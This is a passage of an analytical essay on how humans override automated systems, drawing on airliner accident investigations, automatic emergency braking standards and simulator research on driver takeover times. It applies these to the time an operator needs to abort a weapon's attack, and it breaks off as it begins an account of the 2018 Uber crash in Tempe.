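The first cause the investigators listed was the captain's decision to let his son fly. They also faulted the aircraft for having no warning that the autopilot had released the ailerons, and the manual and training for not preparing pilots for this. They recommended that the Russian authorities work with the aircraft's designers to prevent such releases without a warning, and that airlines train pilots to recover from extreme attitudes. It is hard to tell how much such measures helped. When a crew notices a partial release in time, the flight continues and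 there is no accident to record, so accident records can't show whether warnings made unnoticed releases rarer.

The operator of a munition could miss a partial release even more easily, for example if an abort stopped the steering but left the warhead armed. The operator's screen therefore has to show what the munition is actually doing. A screen that showed the last mode the operator selected would repeat the A310's flaw.

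### Air France 447, 2009: four minutes without a diagnosis

On the night of 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested outside the cockpit. At 02:10:05 UTC, ice blocked the airspeed probes, their readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a simpler mode with less stall protection. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) lists these events as the start of the accident, followed by "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path."

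The autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disconnected when it had no reliable airspeed, as its designers intended. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, gives the full account. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded for 54 seconds. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned the warning, the shaking or the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, just before the warning stopped. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection. All 216 passengers and 12 crew died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation.

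The ice blocked the probes for about a minute at most. If the crew had kept roughly the same attitude and thrust, the aircraft would have flown on until the readings returned. They had plenty of time compared with a munition's dive, and they spent almost all of it on the "judge" term of the time budget. They heard the disconnection alarm and so knew they had control, but they did not work out what the aircraft was doing.

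The stall warning became misleading. Its computer ignored the angle of the airflow when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured airspeed rose enough for the computer to use the data again, and the warning came back. Something similar had happened at Nagoya, where the stall warning stopped after two seconds because the airspeed had dropped below 75 knots. An alarm that can stop when the danger is greatest may be worse than none, since people reasonably take the silence to mean that their last action worked.

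Airbus and Air France had recognised the weakness of the probes and had begun replacing them two days before the crash. According to AVweb, the European regulator had earlier reviewed such icing events and decided not to make replacement mandatory. It required replacement after the crash. The magazine Flying reported that the BEA also asked for better initial and recurrent training so that crews could cope with a sudden loss of airspeed or recover from a stall at high altitude.

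Better probes remove one cause of sudden disconnection, but the effect of the training is harder to establish. Pilots in a simulator usually expect an emergency, so a good performance there is weak evidence of how they would respond to a surprise over an ocean at night, with the captain asleep.

This failure is a risk when a designer makes the operator take manual control to abort an attack, for example by steering a diving munition clear, but not when the operator only has to veto the attack.

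### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: the command that came back

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs. The pilots were flying with the autopilot off and working against the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function Boeing had added to the flight controls.

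The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by trimming the tail to push the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on the preliminary accident reports, describes the original logic. MCAS acted in manual flight, with the flaps up, if either of two sensors measured too steep an airflow angle. A pilot could stop or reverse it with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still too steep five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS trimmed nose-down again.

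The left sensor read too high on both aircraft, by about 20 degrees relative to the right sensor on the Lion Air aircraft and by 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. Correcting the trim does not correct a false reading, so MCAS could activate again. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS first trimmed nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed back, and about five seconds later MCAS trimmed nose-down again. The crew lowered the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, then raised them. Over the next six minutes MCAS trimmed nose-down more than 20 times, or at least once every 18 seconds on average. The crew countered each input but did not fully reverse the last few.

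Each of those corrections successfully overrode the system, but only temporarily. The lasting remedy was to cut power to the trim motor with the two cutout switches and trim by hand. A different crew had done this on the same aircraft's previous flight, with the same false reading, and had landed safely. They needed several cycles to notice that the aircraft was trimming by itself. Their captain then cut the power, restored it, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it again and left it off.

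Before the MAX entered service, Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls by trimming. Boeing also assumed that they would carry out the relevant procedure from memory. These assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. The guidance that the NTSB quotes gives no response time in seconds, but a US House committee later reported that Boeing had assumed four seconds. The committee also found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

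Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the trim movements MCAS would make but not the sensor failure behind them, so they left out most of what the accident crews had to deal with. On the real flights, the failed sensor also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that rattles the control column, and made the two pilots' speed and height readings disagree, which triggered further alerts. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights (the two that crashed and the one before the Lion Air crash) responded differently from one another, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions and the crews' real experience.

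The NTSB saw a resemblance to Air France 447, where a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew identify the blocked probes or the right procedure. After that accident, the BEA had asked the European regulator to study a dedicated warning for such cases. The recommendation was closed in 2019, and the response was rated only "partially adequate". The NTSB asked the FAA to require cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most when many alerts sound together, and to develop better methods for testing assumptions about human responses. In a joint study in 2002, the FAA and industry had called the methods then in use unsatisfactory.

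The first remedy after the Lion Air crash was a change in procedure, which the FAA ordered in November 2018. An expanded flight manual entry described the repeated nose-down trim and told pilots to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was already out of trim and the captain had to keep pulling back to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, someone seems to have turned the electric trim back on, probably to trim with the motor. Two brief nose-up inputs followed. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again and the nose dropped.

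The written procedure was therefore not enough, and Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot trim further than the pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, with simulator training for its pilots. In its first years back, no MAX crashed because of MCAS. This is better evidence than exists for the other three remedies, but it does not show how much the new software, the training and pilots' greater attention to trim each contributed. In a weapon, the equivalent danger is that permission to attack returns too early after an abort.

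### How often override fails

Accident reports explain how override fails, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because investigators have no reason to reconstruct routine autopilot disconnections. Airlines make more than 30 million flights a year, and on most of them a pilot disconnects the autopilot before landing without incident. At 11:11:36, about four minutes before the crash at Nagoya, the first officer also switched off both autopilots with the captain's agreement and continued a normal approach.

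The faults behind these accidents were not always fatal. Crews recovered from all three of the earlier Airbus incidents in which the trim and the pilot worked against each other. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and landed safely. The day before the Lion Air crash, the crew of the aircraft's previous flight reached their destination with the faulty sensor. After landing, their captain reported the speed, height and control-feel alerts to an engineer.

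The good record of routine disconnection is a poor guide to emergencies. In a routine disconnection, the pilot chooses the moment, the aircraft is in trim and both pilots know what will happen next. An operator who aborts an attack is reacting to something unexpected and has a deadline, which may depend on someone else's movements. Measuring the success rate of such aborts would require trials in which operators did not know when, or whether, they would need to abort.

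## How automatic braking works and how a driver overrules it

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) slows or stops a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has braked too little or not at all. Almost all new cars in the United States have some form of it. AEB brakes without anyone's approval, and the driver does not have to take control at speed afterwards, as can happen when a self-driving mode ends. But it sometimes brakes when no collision is imminent, and the driver then needs a way to override it.

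### From sensor to brake

Most systems use a camera, a radar or both. The radar measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing, while the camera is better at distinguishing a pedestrian from a signpost. Software tracks each object and predicts whether the car will hit it. It then works out the time to collision:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

A car doing 80 km/h behind a lorry doing 60 km/h closes on it at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second. If the gap is 20 metres, the time to collision is 3.6 seconds. This calculation assumes that neither vehicle changes speed. The time to collision is undefined for two cars travelling at the same speed, but they can still collide if the one in front brakes, so the software also has to allow for braking.

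As the time to collision falls, the system usually sounds a warning, then brakes gently, then brakes fully. If the driver is braking too weakly, the system adds force. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) includes both braking for the driver and adding to the driver's braking in its description of automatic emergency braking (AEB).

NHTSA's standard for automatic braking is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* gives the text as of August 2026. The car must warn the driver with a red symbol near the driver's line of sight and a rapid, high-pitched beep 15 to 30 decibels louder than the noise in the cabin. It must also mute or turn down the radio. The automatic braking must work between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian.

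### The last moment to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a stationary car, and its brakes can slow it by 9 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

stopping distance = v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 9) ≈ 10.7 metres

where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 13.9 metres per second, the car is 10.7 metres from the obstacle when the time to collision is about 0.77 seconds. Full braking has to start by then.

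A driver has to start reacting much earlier, because the car keeps moving at full speed while the driver reacts. In some of the FMVSS 127 tests, a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, but an unprepared driver may well need 1.5 seconds.

| Time to collision | Distance | What has to happen by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2.27 s | 31.5 m | A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react sees the danger |
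| 1.77 s | 24.6 m | A driver who takes 1 second to react sees the danger |
| 0.77 s | 10.7 m | The brakes are fully on |

Once the time to collision falls below 1.77 seconds, a driver who has not yet noticed the obstacle and takes a second to react can no longer stop in time. The automatic system can start braking a second later than that and still prevent the crash. It can therefore give the driver every chance to brake first, much as the F-16's ground-collision system lets its pilot act first.

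Real brakes take time to build up force. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, assumed in its calculations that deceleration rises at 3 g per second to a peak of 0.9 g. With those figures, the car in the example needs about 13 metres to stop, and the last moment to brake moves to 0.93 seconds before impact.

Braking gently at first gives the system time to check whether the obstacle is real. If the car slows at 4 metres per second squared for half a second and then brakes fully at 9, it has to start about 1.03 seconds before impact. If the obstacle turns out to be a shadow, the gentle braking has slowed the car by only 7 km/h.

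The sensors also need time, and may have little. One FMVSS 127 test moves a child-sized mannequin out from behind parked cars. The Alliance calculated that a narrow car would have about 0.35 seconds to identify the mannequin and begin braking, or only 0.15 seconds if all the test's permitted tolerances were at their least favorable. NHTSA accepted that the tolerances made the test harder than intended and changed them in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), its reply to carmakers who had asked it to reconsider the standard.

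### Accelerator, steering wheel and switch

In many cars, a driver can cancel automatic braking by pressing the accelerator hard or turning the steering wheel sharply. The software treats either action as a sign that the driver has seen the obstacle and means to go past it. The manufacturer has to decide how hard or sharp the action must be, just as autopilot designers have to set a threshold for force on the control column. A driver who stamps on the accelerator while trying to brake makes the same movement as one who wants to override the system.

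This override often comes too late to be much use. A car braking fully from 50 km/h stops in about 1.5 seconds, so a driver who takes that long to realize nothing is there and press the accelerator will already be stationary. From 100 km/h, the same driver would have slowed to about 51 km/h before the override took effect. The override is more useful against the warning and the gentle braking, which come earlier.

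The main international rule, *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers passenger cars and light vans. It requires that the driver be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking. Any positive action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency may count, such as pushing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator. Where the system can foresee the collision early enough, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, which is too short for most drivers to avoid the crash themselves. If the car in the example warned its driver 0.8 seconds before the last moment to brake and then did not brake, a driver who reacted in one second would still hit the obstacle at about 25 km/h.

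FMVSS 127 has no clause on overriding the system with the accelerator or steering wheel, so it neither requires nor expressly forbids this. In its tests, the driver cooperates by releasing the accelerator within half a second of the warning.

The two sets of rules differ on off switches. Regulation 152 lets manufacturers fit one if turning the system off takes more than one action and the system comes back on when the car next starts. Some drivers can bypass the first condition by accident, because switching off a car's stability control may also switch off its emergency braking. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) lists a proposal to require at least two deliberate actions in that case too.

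FMVSS 127 forbids a switch that only turns off automatic braking, except in police vehicles. Another setting, such as a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive, may turn the braking off as a side effect, but it must normally come back on the next time the driver starts the car. The car must also detect faults, including a blocked sensor, and light a warning lamp if the braking no longer meets the standard.

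The Alliance and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow a switch. They gave examples of places where automatic braking is a nuisance or a danger, including parades, racetracks and off-road driving, and pointed out that a kayak on the roof might overhang the windscreen and set it off. Volkswagen also supplied data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, which had made over 12 million trips. Only 0.2 percent of the cars had their braking switched off more than ten times, and the companies put the share of trips affected below 0.005 percent. (That is at most about 600 trips, which those 60 or so cars could account for by themselves.)

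NHTSA replied that a well-designed system would detect the kayak and turn itself off, and that European drivers might not behave like American ones. The data can support either side, because if hardly anyone uses the switch, allowing it does little harm, but few drivers seem to need it.

### A standard still waiting to apply

NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. The Alliance challenged it in court in January 2025. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court paused the case that February while the government reviewed the standard.

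On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the automatic emergency braking deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes this as an extension, but the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment.

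The reason for the delay is that in early tests, 2025 models could not reliably avoid a collision at high speed or in poor light. Two years earlier, NHTSA had been more optimistic, citing tests in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target every time at 70 km/h rose from 10 percent for 2023 models to 56 percent for 2024 models. The FMVSS 127 tests allow no contact at speeds up to 80 km/h without any help from the driver, and up to 100 km/h with some driver braking. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a road-safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

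### Braking too late and braking without cause

The largest US investigation of false braking concerns Honda's CR-V and Accord. It opened in February 2022 with 278 complaints about an estimated 1.73 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022). By the time the agency widened the investigation to almost 3 million vehicles, it had 1,294 complaints, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. That is about one for every 2,300 vehicles. Combining the complaints with reports from Honda and other sources, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be connected to the fault.

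A second investigation covers 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles, according to FOX 5 DC's *US probing 295K Honda vehicles over inadvertent automatic emergency braking* (2025). NHTSA had received 106 complaints from the public, three of them about crashes, and nobody had died. Adding Honda's own reports and removing duplicates brought the total to 475. The Brake Report's *Honda AEB System Investigation Expanded* notes that Honda thought some customers had misunderstood how the system worked, while many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the problem or called it normal.

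False braking also affects trucks. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a magazine for truck drivers, describes an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks that began in May 2023 with 18 complaints and was still open in late 2026. Some of those trucks had stopped completely in a traffic lane. Drivers have also blamed false braking on bridge shadows and on guardrails along a bend.

None of these figures is a failure rate, because many drivers never complain, some complaints may describe justified braking, and nobody has counted the crashes the same vehicles avoided.

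A designer can reduce false braking by making the system wait longer before it brakes, because its prediction improves as the car gets closer. But if the car in the example starts braking even a tenth of a second too late, it hits the obstacle at 18 km/h. Late braking still helps, because that is far better than hitting it at 50 km/h. A late abort, however, may achieve nothing if the munition can no longer turn clear of the people below.

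The choice is harder at higher speeds. The last moment to brake is about 1.5 seconds before impact at 100 km/h and half that at 50 km/h, while the time a driver needs to swerve hardly changes. Moving two metres sideways at 6 metres per second squared takes about 0.8 seconds. At 50 km/h, a driver who has not begun to swerve by the last moment to brake has almost run out of time to do so, but at 100 km/h the driver may be about to change lanes safely when the system has to brake. Toyota similarly argued to NHTSA that higher test speeds force earlier braking and that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends. Volkswagen made the argument about pedestrians, who may step back by themselves.

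Volkswagen and Toyota asked NHTSA to let cars hit the target in its tests at up to 10 km/h. In the worked example, the change would let braking start only 0.03 seconds later, so it would do very little to reduce false braking. NHTSA estimated that, among pedestrians alone, the change would cause one additional death and more than 2,000 additional injuries a year, nearly all minor.

NHTSA called the carmakers' fears of more false braking speculative and had no figures of its own. It assumed that the rate would stay the same under the new standard, FMVSS 127. The standard includes only two tests for false braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, and the system may not add 0.25 g or more of braking in either. NHTSA plans to handle other cases through defect investigations and recalls. In November 2026 it asked the public for data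 on false braking, which suggests that the question is less settled than its earlier reply implied.

### Why so little depends on the driver

Automatic braking can work with an inattentive driver because it acts for only a second or two and usually leaves the car standing still, which is safe on most roads. The driver then has time to work out what happened. Unnecessary braking usually causes a fright and a short delay, while the crash it is meant to prevent can kill. A designer can therefore accept some unnecessary braking in return for fewer crashes, even if the driver can rarely override it in time.

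The exception is a car following close behind. Suppose it is also doing 50 km/h, one second behind, when the car in front brakes fully with no hazard ahead. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the cars collide at about 40 km/h. The driver in front can do almost nothing to prevent this, because their car loses most of its speed before they could press the accelerator. NHTSA expects the risk to be small because most cars, including those following, now have automatic braking. But a following car's system has to detect the sudden stop in time, and an older car or a motorcycle may not have one.

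## How long drivers need to take back control

Automatic braking works whether or not the driver is paying attention. Under conditional automation, the car does all the driving on certain roads, and the driver may watch a film but has to take over on request when the system reaches its limits. SAE International, an engineering body, puts this at level 3 on its scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road the whole time. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are level 2 systems, and UNECE also places driver control assistance systems at that level.

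Like a weapon operator on the loop, a level 2 driver may have to notice trouble unaided. A level 3 driver should first get a request to take over, and the designer has to decide how many seconds before the system reaches its limit to send it.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The main international rule for conditional automation is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive in place of the driver on motorway-type roads, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. The rule took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) came into force in January 2023, raising the limit to 130 km/h and adding provisions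 for changing lanes.

The regulation calls the request a transition demand. The system must issue one when it is about to reach a limit, such as the end of the motorway, or when it detects a fault or a situation it cannot handle. It must also watch for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movements. If it detects too few of these signs for 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the driver does not respond within another 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

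UNECE requires any built-in screen that the driver is using for something else, such as watching a film, to switch off when the system tells the driver to take over, so that it doesn't distract from the warning. Within four seconds, the warning must intensify and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. The system keeps driving in the meantime.

The driver can take over by pressing a button while holding the steering wheel, or by steering, braking or accelerating with hands on the wheel. As with an autopilot, the force on the wheel must exceed a threshold that the manufacturer sets. During a transition demand, the system can also hand over control as soon as the driver holds the wheel, if it can confirm that the driver is attentive. This check guards against handing control to a driver who has just woken up and grabbed the wheel before looking at the road.

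If nobody responds, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. It then turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing.

| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds of waiting for the driver | 167 m | 361 m |
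| Braking to a standstill at 4 m/s² | 4.2 s, 35 m | 9.0 s, 163 m |
| From the demand to standstill | 14.2 s, 201 m | 19.0 s, 524 m |

For a limit that the system can foresee, such as an exit, the takeover demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, that means at least half a kilometre ahead. Sensors do not always reach that far, so the regulation also requires the system to perform an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent, braking or swerving without waiting for the driver.

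Under these rules, the driver does not have to take over within a second or two. The system keeps driving until either the driver or a fallback that needs no human has taken over. If the driver responds too slowly, the car may stop in a motorway lane, which is only fairly safe because it may cause a traffic jam or a rear-end crash.

### The first deliberate input

Takeover time is the time between the request to take over and the driver's first deliberate control input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. Researchers generally count an input once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 percent. They do not count putting hands back on the wheel, because that may be little more than a reflex.

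*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest pool of measurements, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of that range reflects differences in what experimenters asked drivers to do. Drivers who had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds on average. The average of almost 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so drivers had no reason to hurry. In experiments that compared a long warning with a short one, drivers given the long warning took 1.35 seconds longer. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. Given time, drivers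 check the mirrors and adjust their seats before they take the wheel.

The same analysis shows how much other conditions matter. Each figure below comes from experiments that changed one condition and left the rest alone.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone or tablet | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
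| Traffic around the car, compared with an empty road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s | Statistically significant |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |
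| A sound or vibration, compared with a light alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |

Holding a device delays a driver's takeover more than watching a film does, probably because the driver has to put the device down. In a separate experiment, members of the same group found that drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the signal. An operator whose finger already rests on an abort button avoids most of that movement time.

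Talking on the phone seems to slow drivers less than heavy traffic does. Liang and colleagues reproduce figures from an experiment in which younger drivers took 2.58 seconds to take back control in light traffic, 2.76 seconds in light traffic during a hands-free conversation, and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Age had no consistent effect in the pooled data, although in one experiment with drivers who were reading, older people took 4.33 seconds and younger people took 3.61.

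Several of these delays can occur together. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. For an urgent situation with an audible warning, a driver looking at a fixed screen and no other traffic nearby, it gives 2.15 seconds. A handheld device multiplies this by about 1.26 and traffic by about 1.20, so a driver with both would take

2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds.

Neither the table nor the model includes fatigue, because few experimenters recorded how drowsy their drivers were. Liang and colleagues list fatigue among the causes of slow takeovers and point out that long passive monitoring can cause it. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator study in which drivers who may have been asleep had 30 seconds to take over. The seat rose from a reclining position, a voice asked the driver to take over, and the car stopped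 if the time ran out.

### The slow drivers behind the average

Allowing drivers only the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would be too short for a large share of them. Most drivers take close to the average, but a few take far longer. Conditions that raise the average also tend to spread the times more widely (the correlation between average and spread is 0.82).

The slowest drivers' response times can be estimated from published figures. In the experiment on traffic density, younger drivers in medium traffic averaged 3.32 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.44. Suppose their times followed a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that often fits human response times. Then half would respond within about 3 seconds, but the slowest 5 percent would need more than 6 seconds and the slowest 1 percent more than 8. About one in 44 would still not have touched the controls after 7 seconds,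 a warning time that many experimenters use.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long 26 drivers needed to take control when there was no urgency. The drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until the car prompted them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The car would have travelled about 60 metres before the quickest takeover and 800 metres before the slowest. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

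Under Regulation 157, a car at that speed with an unresponsive driver could be standing still about 18 seconds after the demand, almost 8 seconds before the slowest takeover in the experiment. That driver may have been able to act sooner, because the prompt gave no reason to rush and the regulation's warnings become more insistent. Even so, the delay shows why Eriksson and Stanton want designers to plan for the whole range of drivers rather than the average.

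They also warn against using lead times from emergency experiments for routine handovers. People can respond within 7 seconds when they have to, but they may swerve or brake harshly. That is acceptable if they are avoiding a crash, but if the car is merely approaching its exit, the hurried takeover creates a new hazard for everyone nearby.

### How long it takes to understand the road

A driver can press the brake before knowing what is happening. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) examined how quickly people become aware of the traffic around them. In the experiment, 34 people watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway, each lasting between 1 and 20 seconds and showing four or six other cars. After each clip, they placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own.

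Viewers placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, after which accuracy hardly improved. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Knowing where a car is belongs to the first level of situation awareness, while knowing that it is closing on you is much nearer to the second and third. The task was harder than driving in one way, since viewers had to remember every car, including those that posed no danger. It was also easier in another, because they were watching attentively from the start and had no film or phone to put aside.

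Drivers take a similar time to regain their ability to spot hazards. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016) describes an experiment in which drivers in a simulated car did a task for more than a minute and were told not to look at the road. They then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard appeared, such as a place from which a pedestrian might step out. Eye-tracking showed that people who had driven throughout noticed nearly 40 percent more hazards than those given 4 seconds. According to Lu and colleagues, returning drivers needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as those who had driven throughout.

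*Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, from the Dutch national road-safety institute SWOV, reports that drivers also missed many hazards with 4 or 6 seconds' notice. In the simulator experiment, fifty people played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. Those given 4 seconds to take over looked at 29 percent of the latent hazards on average, and those given 6 seconds looked at 47 percent. Even the 6-second group missed about half the hazards, although its takeover time would have looked good in a table of averages.

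These figures matter more for weapons than the time needed to reach a steering wheel, because a drone operator also has to interpret a scene before judging it. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* applies the same experiments to people who supervise self-driving vehicles from a distance. It cites British guidelines that require a remote operator to match the awareness and response time of a safety driver in the car, which is demanding for someone who sees the road only through cameras.

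### A first input and a good input

After the first input, the driver still has to get the car under steady control. Lu and colleagues cite simulator research in which this took up to 20 or even 40 seconds. Some drivers don't manage it before the danger arrives. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes drivers who pressed the brake and could then do nothing more to avoid a collision, even though their takeover times would count as successful responses. Other researchers recommend stopping the car automatically, without asking the driver to take over, in situations where recovery is so unlikely.

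Drivers given less warning can respond sooner but drive worse. In a 2013 simulator experiment, drivers with 5 seconds to avoid a stationary obstacle responded after 2.10 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds responded after 2.89 seconds. The 5-second group braked and steered more abruptly. In another experiment, few people given 2 seconds got past a hazard safely, while those given 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better.

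Warning time, which driving researchers call the time budget, is the interval between the takeover request and the system's limit. It covers only the right-hand side of the inequality for stopping a weapon. Liang and colleagues compare experiments whose recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds. The proposed five-second rule for weapons, which rests on data of this kind, is at the bottom of that range.

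For ten of those experiments, Liang and colleagues subtracted the average takeover time from the recommended warning time. Drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, which left a buffer of 6.00 seconds. This buffer, more than two-thirds of the warning time, covered what happened after the first input and allowed for slower drivers.

Warning drivers earlier helps only up to a point. If the request to take over comes long before any visible problem, drivers may think it is a false alarm and ignore it. A fixed warning time also covers different distances at different speeds, and one group of researchers judged 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. They acknowledge that predicting takeover time needs more work, and a prediction of the average would still not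 account for drivers who take much longer.

### What simulator experiments leave out

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. More recent studies have used test tracks and public roads, but *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* still describes the research as mainly simulator-based. Participants in a simulator are in no danger from a crash, so they may respond less urgently than they would on a motorway.

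Other features of the experiments make people look faster than they are. Like pilots in a simulator, the participants expect an emergency. In the Southampton experiment, requests to take over came every 30 to 45 seconds, while the owner of a reliable car might go for weeks without one. In 92 of the 129 pooled studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and people are about a second faster the second time. The reported averages also leave out participants who did not react at all, even though these drivers would crash.

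Data from real cars do not consistently show whether simulators overstate or understate the delay. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the pooled experiments. The drivers were probably trained test drivers who were already watching the road and had far less to catch up on than someone reading a newspaper, so the shorter time does not necessarily mean that simulators exaggerate the delay.

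Zhang and colleagues trust the direction of their effects more than the exact number of seconds, and say their results cannot establish what warning time is safe. I would use the averages as a lower limit. Drivers in a simulator expect something to happen, so a design that leaves less time than they need is unlikely to work for someone taken by surprise.

Some cars on the road give drivers less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations that their steering systems could not handle. When the takeover request came, the cars were on average 0.56 and 0.47 seconds from leaving their lanes. A driver who relied on the request would have had to understand it and steer in about half a second, less than the quickest average in the 129 studies.

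### Tempe, 2018: one second of suppressed braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system, and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

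| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
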